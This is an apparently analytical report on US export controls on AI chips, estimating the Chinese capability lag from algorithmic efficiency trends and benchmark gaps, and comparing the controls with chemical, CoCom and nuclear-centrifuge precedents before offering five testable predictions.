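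According to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware, which export controls can withhold, explains only part of that fall.

### How fast the need for computing falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Models from different years are hard to compare because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, soon become too easy. The researchers therefore put 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto a single scale. They then separated the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods with the formula

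C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability on that scale, F is the number of operations in its training, and b is the quality of the methods. The constant k measures how much capability increases with more computing. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, a developer could therefore cut F each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 5.9.

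The weak point is k, which differed across Meta's three families of models. The estimated yearly gain was four, five or twenty times depending on the family, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before.

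A direct experiment gave a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing requirement 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of a 10^26 run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones, so a small test probably misses part of the gain. For the same reason, a laboratory limited to small runs may get less out of a published method than a laboratory with many chips.

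The table shows how many months a laboratory with less computing power than the leader would need to match what the leader can do today, if the laboratory learns each new method as soon as the leader does and its own computing power stays the same.

| Laboratory's computing, as a share of the leader's | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 6× a year | Methods improve 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
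| One third | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| One thirtieth | 37 months | 23 months | 14 months |

With a tenth of the computing, the laboratory has to wait until methods are ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. With a thirtieth of the computing, it would wait less than eight months longer.

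In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If chips achieve 40% of their top speed in training, about 29,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in 100 days. Smugglers probably brought more than twenty times that many H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so the controls are unlikely to keep every Chinese laboratory from a training run of that size.

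Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A final training run can use relatively little computing because researchers learned how to do it from thousands of earlier experiments. A laboratory short of chips therefore saves computing on the final run only if it can learn the results of experiments it lacked the chips to run.

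### Reaching a capability and catching the leader

After 15 months, the laboratory in the example can do what the leader could do at the start, but the leader has used the same better methods on ten times as many chips. As methods improve, more developers can afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and every developer gets more from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. In their illustration, a big company reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized one follows, and an individual can eventually afford it, but by then the big company is far ahead again.

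The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the capability gap. Two laboratories with the same methods have the same b, so a tenfold difference in computing leaves a gap of 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, however good the methods become. Leading models gain about 0.55 a year on that scale, about 0.30 from better methods and the rest from more computing. A laboratory that always has a tenth of the leader's computing should therefore stay about eight months behind. If its chips never increase while the leader keeps buying, it should fall a further five or six months behind each year. The uncertainty about k affects the size of these gaps but not their direction.

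Pilz and colleagues find that the follower does catch up when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-equipped developer has almost nothing left to gain on that task. In their model, they first assume that everyone learns new methods at the same time, then relax that assumption. Developers do not always publish their methods. OpenAI released details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

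Secrecy may matter more now, because at least one leading company, OpenAI, seems to have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though 机器之心 notes that METR did not find an equal acceleration in broader capability scores. If unpublished methods are behind the change, a follower has lost some of the gains that the calculation above assumes it gets automatically.

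### The gap at the end of 2026

The best Chinese models that outsiders can compare directly are mostly open-weight, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

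The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This shows that a Chinese company under chip controls can beat a company with one of the world's largest cloud businesses at making open-weight models. It doesn't compare the two countries' best work, because American companies keep their strongest models closed.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in general capability, averaging four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared scores in October and found the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, while two closed models had reached 171, but they warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. K3.1 Pro may not narrow this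 gap much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

These comparisons probably understate how far behind the followers are, partly because they leave out models that the leading companies use only internally. In September Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 181.8 on its own version of Epoch AI's index, above the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Counting such models would add a month or two to the gap. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

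The difference in chips gives a crude estimate of how far behind China should be. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China, including rented chips, is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading designers have sold. With equal methods, a sevenfold difference should leave China about seven months behind. The measured gaps of three to ten months fit that figure reasonably well and don't suggest that Chinese developers also use much worse methods. The agreement may be partly luck, however, because national totals don't show how many chips a single laboratory put into a single model.

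### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, then about seven months old. Until then, many people in the United States had assumed that the chip gap would keep Chinese models well behind. SemiAnalysis scores GPT-4o at 95.5 and V3 at 94.1 on a composite of four tests. DeepSeek said that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to stay under the first American export thresholds, and that the final run would have cost less than $6 million at rental prices. Its engineers reduced the computation needed by designing the model so that only a small part of it processed each word.

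In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. The two releases were weaker evidence that the controls had failed than many commentators thought. The $6 million figure excluded research and earlier experiments, and the H800s were exported through a gap in the rules that BIS had already closed. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

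By Raschka's measure, R1 was still 130 days behind the closed models at its release, about twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly two years later. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks while open models lower the price of older ones.

### Distillation

A developer can also use fewer chips through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and uses the answers as training examples. It pays for those answers, but not for the chips and experiments that the stronger model's builder needed to make them good. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate because counting the operations in the final training run can miss the computing that went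 into the stronger model.

Selling a model's answers transfers no chips or weights, so even the American control on model weights, before BIS removed it, did not cover ordinary answers. The main barriers are the sellers' terms of use, which forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and the sellers' efforts to detect customers who do. Answers can be copied as easily as any document, so one good collection can train any number of models.

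American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation since at least January 2025, when OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done it. The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes action by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, further complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its countermeasures. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months, and some critics took this as confirmation that Chinese progress depended on copying.

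Moonshot denied the accusation and said that the gains in Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, came from the company's own changes to the basic design. 佘, a Chinese commentator, presents K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because it appeared after the new defences were in place.

Neither side has proved its case in public. A developer can invent a new design and still train it on a rival's answers, so the design changes don't rule out distillation. K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the question either, because Moonshot built it on K3 and could have used answers collected earlier. According to Maier, Moonshot attributes the improvement to substantially more computing for reinforcement learning, which suggests that chips still mattered. The accusers sell competing models, and two quiet months are too few to tell whether their defences worked or Moonshot was simply between releases.

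The strongest point in defence of export controls is that distillation can speed up a follower but cannot make it the leader. A follower needs a better model to copy, and it cannot query the models that American companies keep to themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow too, because they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

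### A control meant to stop dangerous uses

Some dangerous uses become possible once a model reaches a certain level of capability, no matter how advanced the leader's models are by then. A control meant to prevent these uses has to keep barred users below that level, and better methods make this harder every year.

BIS's limit for data centres that serve Chinese customers could quickly become less effective as training methods improve. The 757 H100s that fit under the limit would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under nine months a year from now, and in about six weeks the year after. To keep the limit equally strict, BIS would have to cut it to about 126 H100s and then to 21. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a similar correction to American AI safety laws.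 California and New York apply their rules to developers that use more than 10^26 operations, and according to 机器之心 the company wants a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

Open-weight models already have dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his position after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October.

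Chip controls may still have delayed such models by some months, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Pilz and colleagues expect the companies with the most computing power to discover dangerous capabilities first and so have a chance to warn governments and build defences. This head start helps in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find a weakness before an attacker does. It helps less in biology, since a better model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design. For biology, they suggest restricting what an attacker would need next, through controls on laboratory equipment and checks on DNA orders.

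### A control meant to keep a lead

Better methods weaken a control much less if it aims only to keep American developers ahead, because those developers can use the methods too. Such a control has to preserve the difference in computing power. The lead would stay about the same length if Chinese companies' chip supply grew as fast as their American rivals', and would lengthen if it grew more slowly. Large-scale smuggling or a successful Chinese chip industry would shorten the lead.

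A country that can run ten times as many copies of its models has an advantage over a country whose models are equally good. Pilz and colleagues point out that this advantage could extend to research, because a company with more chips could use more automated researchers to improve its methods. A lead in chips would then produce a lead in knowledge, and the gap could widen even if chip smuggling continued at its present rate.

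The lead is currently somewhere between three months and a year, and its value depends on the task. A six-month lead matters a great deal to a network's defenders if attackers have only six-month-old models, but far less to an army that wants a model to summarise reports, because the older models can already do that.

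## Does the chemical record predict the fate of AI controls?

A Chinese lag of three months to a year is roughly what the chemical record would lead a cautious reader to expect. Iraq and Iran both obtained chemical weapons despite the controls, and Iraq paid more for them. Applied to AI, the inference runs:

1. Controls on chemical and biological equipment delayed determined states without stopping them.
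2. The controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools resemble the older controls in the ways that matter.
3. The AI controls will therefore delay China without stopping it.

The first premise is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, since any delay to Iraq's chemical programme was short and the controls hindered its biological programme more. The known cases are also a biased sample. A government that tried to buy a reaction vessel in 1990, was refused and gave up would not appear in any inspector's report, so the controls may have worked best in cases that were never recorded. This bias matters less for China, which decided long ago to build advanced AI.

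"Stopping" also means something different for AI. Iraq wanted enough chemical agent to fight a war, and the delay ended once it had that amount. AI developers never reach such a point, so a delay can keep them behind the leader for as long as the competition lasts.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". They group chips with fissile material and chemical precursors as inputs that governments can withhold, and cite the Australia Group as an example. They reason that more computing makes a model more capable, much as more fissile material can make a bomb more powerful. But they have "rogue actors" in mind, and the chemical record is a better guide to those than to China, because a small state or a terrorist group resembles Libya or Aum Shinrikyo in its money, its staff and the amount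 of equipment it could use.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the October 2022 US chip controls as the start of a de facto non-proliferation regime and predicts that governments will keep strengthening them step by step. The paper appeared in July 2025, the same month the Trump administration reversed its block on the H20. Washington has since loosened the rules for the H200 and tightened them for rented computing.

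### Seven differences

The second premise is weaker. The AI controls differ from the older ones in at least seven ways. Some of these differences suggest that the AI controls will work better than the older record predicts, and others suggest that they will work worse.

| | Chemical and biological controls | AI controls | Effect on the AI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity needed | A few shiploads of precursor or one line of fermenters | Hundreds of thousands of chips, to compete with the leaders | Stronger |
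| Ageing of the goods | Fermenters bought in 1983 still worked in 1989 | Each new generation makes older chips less competitive | Stronger for chips, no help for tools |
| The target's industry | Iraq imported about 95% of its precursors | China designs and makes its own chips | Weaker |
| Legal basis | A ban on use, later bans on possession | No treaty | Weaker |
| Suppliers | Firms in dozens of countries | Firms in about five | Stronger while the governments agree |
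| Sellers' profits | Small beside the sellers' other business | Billions of dollars a quarter | Weaker |
| Stability of policy | Slow changes by consensus | Several reversals since 2025 | Weaker |

The biggest difference in favour of the AI controls is the quantity a buyer needs. Smuggling 2,000 H100s into China adds about 0.07% to the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use, and doubling that total would take 1,400 such shipments. But one shipment is enough for a buyer who needs only 2,000 chips, as the fermenters from Abu Ghraib were for Al Hakam.

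Rapid obsolescence strengthens controls on chips but not controls on the tools that make them. An H100 bought in 2023 already competes with much faster chips, so a barred buyer has to go on smuggling newer ones to keep up. A lithography machine stays useful for years, as Iraq's second-hand fermenters did. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, note that Chinese firms stockpiled the older type of lithography machine after the United States announced its controls but before its partners announced theirs.

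China's wealth and industry are strong reasons to doubt that the AI controls will work. Lind and Mastanduno, two political scientists at Dartmouth College, note that China started with foreign technology in solar cells and lithium-ion batteries and now supplies about 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of batteries. China is also putting the latest phase of a $50 billion state fund into lithography and chip-design software. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research centre, argues that the American embargo of 1950 pushed China towards the Soviet Union, whose 156 industrial projects prepared it to build nuclear weapons by 1964. This overstates the embargo's role, because China had signed its alliance with Moscow in February 1950, before it entered the Korean War and before the embargo. China did receive Soviet help, but no country could now give it the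 same help with EUV lithography, because only ASML makes the machines.

The lack of a treaty also weakens the AI controls. Iraq's buyers had to hide behind a pesticide company because most suppliers would not knowingly help to make nerve gas. A data centre operator in Johor who rents chips to a Shanghai start-up has no such scruple and, until November 2026, was usually breaking no law. The Australia Group also worked without the Chemical Weapons Convention for its first twelve years, which narrows the difference, but it was controlling a weapon that had just killed people in Iran. Policymakers who want strict controls on AI have no comparable event to point to. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then on the board of OpenAI, asked CyberScoop in 2023 whether governments had to wait for one.

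Having few suppliers makes the AI controls stronger as long as the suppliers' governments agree. But selling to China pays far better than selling to Iraq did. Phillips Petroleum could turn down Iraq's second order without hurting its business, whereas the chairman of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix has said "We won't be able to recover" if the company gives up the Chinese market. Scandal makes sellers more cautious despite the profits. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed. Other sellers will probably check their customers more carefully after that, at least for a while.

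Frequent policy changes do the most avoidable damage. By August 2025 the US government had again allowed sales of the H20 and of chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the result as the worst of both worlds, because suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it. Reversals also give Beijing a reason to build its own industry, and they do not reliably keep chips out of China in the meantime. The Australia Group's consensus rule makes it slow, but the rule also prevents any member from trading away a listed item in a tariff negotiation.

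The AI controls should have more effect than the chemical controls in their first years, because the differences that strengthen them are mostly physical and hold today. They should then lose that effect faster, because the differences that weaken them are industrial and political, and China's industry in particular will matter more each year.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

For a rivalry between great powers, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) may be a better precedent than the chemical record. The United States and its allies, including most NATO members and Japan, used it from 1949 to 1994 to try to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Like the Australia Group, CoCom was an informal arrangement with common control lists, but it covered computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, and its target was a superpower.

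Nobody measured the effect of Cold War export controls with much confidence. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later estimated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years a decade later, and it blamed Soviet acquisitions for the decline. The two estimates for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, even if they covered somewhat different products. The department also wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to exaggerate the decline.

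Soviet agents and front companies obtained a great deal of Western technology. The deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had. Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it used this technology badly. Installing an unfamiliar machine could make factory managers miss their quotas. In one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

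If Soviet inefficiency explains much of CoCom's apparent success, export controls were less effective than its record suggests, and the same controls would achieve less against China. This is the most important of the three lessons Lind and Mastanduno draw, and the evidence for it is good. Chinese firms work for demanding customers, compete with one another, and have absorbed foreign technology in one industry after another.

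Lind and Mastanduno's next lesson is that short control lists grow. American officials promised a "small yard" of controlled goods with a "high fence" around it, but CoCom began with similar intentions, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was defending controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Since Lind and Mastanduno wrote in September 2025, BIS has extended its rules to rented chips and to sales in five more countries, and Congress has taken up bills on chip tracking, Blackwell sales and foreign toolmakers. Lind and Mastanduno expect a larger list to be harder to enforce, because officials have more applications to judge and allies have more trade to lose.

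The remaining lesson is that controls depend on allies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union nine precision milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused Soviet requests until it learned that French firms were already selling similar equipment. The Takshashila Institution says the sale was worth about $17 million and repeats a Defense Department estimate that the damage would cost $30 billion to repair. The second figure is somewhat suspect for the same reason as the department's lead times. Whatever the true figure, the sale of just nine machines mattered. The parallel today is a handful of lithography machines, since nine smuggled AI chips would not matter.

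Allies have more to lose now than they did under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate, and has repeatedly restricted exports of critical minerals. For these reasons Lind and Mastanduno reject Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein's proposal for a new multilateral body, which its supporters call "CoCom's daughter". A formal body would force South Korea, among others, to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. The best argument for such a body is China's stockpiling of lithography machines, which allies would have prevented by announcing their rules on the same day.

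Lind and Mastanduno are least convincing when they suggest that the controls may be improving China's technology. Their evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model and a 2023 Huawei phone with a Chinese-made chip. But DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia hardware that BIS's controls had failed to cover, and Huawei's AI chips have fallen further behind Nvidia's since 2020.

### Uranium centrifuges

Supporters of denial often prefer the nuclear precedent. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict trade in the equipment for making these materials. The Takshashila Institution calls the result an "Iron Gate" and attributes such successes to how much of the supply chain the controlling countries hold and how well they cooperate. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*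 (Gheorghe, 2019) similarly argues that fewer states can buy what a weapons programme needs when suppliers act as a cartel, and that competition among great powers tends to break cartels up.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, studied the history of the gas centrifuge, the machine that most recent programmes have used to enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly every state can now build the basic design, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or controlled materials. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had looked at 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. In his account, the technical barrier fell during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary manufacturing had advanced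 beyond what a centrifuge requires.

Kemp still gives the controls a small role. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their governments could not run a research programme, and he thinks technical barriers made those failings worse. That fits the chemical and biological record, in which the same export refusal hurt badly organised programmes more than competent ones. China can plainly run a research programme, so this part of Kemp's argument does not support the chip controls.

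Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist, gives supply controls more credit, arguing that they can frustrate and delay a nuclear programme even when they do not deny it the technology. In her account, leaders repeatedly decide whether to speed up a programme or turn back as money and threats change. If she is right, each year of delay gives a government another chance to change its mind. Kemp's evidence is compatible with this, because most of the countries in his study that mastered centrifuges never built a weapon.

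This benefit does not carry over to AI. A government can do without a bomb, but a large economy is unlikely to give up AI because its chips arrived late. A delay might still leave time for an agreement between the two countries. Robert Trager was doubtful about such an agreement, telling CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they thought vital to their security unless they had a military substitute.

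Forecasts of how long a country would take to build nuclear weapons have also been badly wrong. President Truman and many of his aides convinced themselves, against their scientists' advice, that the Soviet Union would need decades to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

### Which precedent fits best

The answer depends on what the AI controls are for, and American officials give more than one purpose. When BIS issued its rule on rented computing, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in the AI race.

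CoCom is the closest precedent for controls meant to keep a lead. Like the AI controls, it tried to hold a rival power some years behind in technologies with broad civilian uses, and it depended on allies who wanted to trade. Its history suggests that such a lead can last for decades, but also that the controls may deserve only part of the credit. AI controls should benefit from the fact that suppliers are more concentrated in advanced chipmaking than they were in most of the goods on CoCom's lists. But China uses what it obtains far better than the Soviet Union did, which should weaken the controls and will probably matter more over ten years.

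Kemp's centrifuges are the better guide to whether controls can keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's reach. The technology needed to build a centrifuge stayed the same, and ordinary industry eventually surpassed it. The ability a model needs to find weaknesses in software also stays the same, and better training methods put it within reach of more buyers every year, so hardware controls can only postpone its spread. Chatham House starts from a similar premise and argues that governments should also limit cloud access and the use of the models themselves, so that a buyer has to get past several controls at once. Those limits would not help once a developer has published a model's weights.

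The chemical record remains the best guide to buyers like Iraq and Libya. The November 2026 rule applies to companies from China and also from Russia, Iran and Cuba, which are far less able than China to replace Nvidia's chips with their own. The AI controls may well do better against these three countries than the chemical controls did, because China has few AI chips to spare and no other country outside the controls makes good ones. If Huawei begins to export many chips, Gheorghe's argument about cartels would apply, and the three countries would have a second seller.

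### The dispute over "peaceful uses"

CoCom was accountable only to its members, whereas the Australia Group and the chip controls face objections from many governments that reject the idea that a few suppliers may decide who buys civilian equipment. China has turned this complaint into three UN General Assembly resolutions titled "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". According to the *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the resolutions aim to protect every member state's right to use science and technology peacefully while still preventing proliferation.

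Support for the resolutions has grown from 78 votes in favour in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, a little over half of the UN's 193 members (SIPRI 2024). The United States was among 55 countries that voted against the first resolution, according to Kristin Huang of the *South China Morning Post*. India and Mexico, the Australia Group's two newest members, have abstained. Kazakhstan, the first non-member to declare that it follows the Group's rules, has voted in favour each time. Brazil switched from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024, just after chairing two of the other export control regimes.

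The 2024 text added a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". Many governments read the resolutions as a response to American controls on chips, and some said so in the debate. The Australia Group has a good answer to the general complaint. As Brockmann notes, its guidelines commit members not to impede trade that could not contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and the treaties behind them promise exchange for peaceful purposes, though they oblige nobody to sell. No such bargain underlies the chip controls. They cover every company based in China, so their supporters cannot say that they affect only a few suspicious buyers, and a chairman's talk of winning a race strengthens Beijing's case.

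China's conduct also weakens its case. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and remains active in it. In a separate account of Chinese export controls, SIPRI finds that Beijing has strengthened its system since 2020, preparing the way for using controls to compete with other powers and put economic pressure on them.

SIPRI found few signs that the votes had affected the regimes' work, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had harmed much more. The slower danger is that developing countries could stop copying the Australia Group's lists into their own laws. If they stopped because they resented the chip controls, those controls would have damaged an older regime that protects against a weapon nearly every country agrees to ban.

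In the UN debate, Western governments also cited studies showing that countries with export controls trade more in advanced goods. But the trade could be the cause of the controls, since countries with a large high-technology trade have more reason to adopt them. Developing countries blamed export controls for their limited access to technology, but SIPRI points to recent analyses that find several causes, with sanctions often mattering more than export controls.

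### Five predictions

The prediction that AI controls will "delay without stopping" is too vague to test, because almost any outcome short of total success or failure would fit it. The following versions are specific enough to be proven wrong.

1. **The lag will persist.** During 2027 the best Chinese open-weight model will trail the best publicly available American model by three to twelve months on average, measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An average below three months would suggest that a shortage of chips no longer holds Chinese developers back much. An average above twelve would mean that the controls work better than either the chemical record or CoCom suggests.

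2. **Smuggling will supply a smaller share of China's computing power.** Epoch AI put the share at about a third at the end of 2025, counting only chips inside China. It should be lower at the end of 2027, because smugglers must move more chips every year to keep their share while Chinese factories expand. If the same method gives a third or more, large buyers can scale up smuggling more easily than the argument from quantity assumes.

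3. **China will replace memory before lithography.** By the end of 2028 more than half of Huawei's new AI chips will carry high-bandwidth memory made in China. At the end of 2030 the number of chips on sale that a Chinese EUV machine has printed will still be zero. Companies such as TechInsights, which take chips apart, can check both figures. An earlier Chinese EUV chip would badly damage the case for controlling fabrication tools.

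4. **Allies will move slowly.** China will still provide more than 15% of ASML's sales in 2027, compared with about 30% in 2025. ASML publishes the figure. A lower share would probably mean that the Netherlands had accepted American terms much faster than CoCom's members usually did, although a fall in Chinese demand could have the same effect.

5. **The numbers in the rules will change again.** By the end of November 2028, two years after BIS issued its latest rule, it will have altered either the 4,800 TPP threshold for chips or the 12,000,000 TPP limit for data centres that serve Chinese customers. There is perhaps one chance in ten that both survive. If they do, American policy will have become far steadier than it was during the disputes over the H20 and H200, and one of the main reasons to expect the controls to weaken will have gone.
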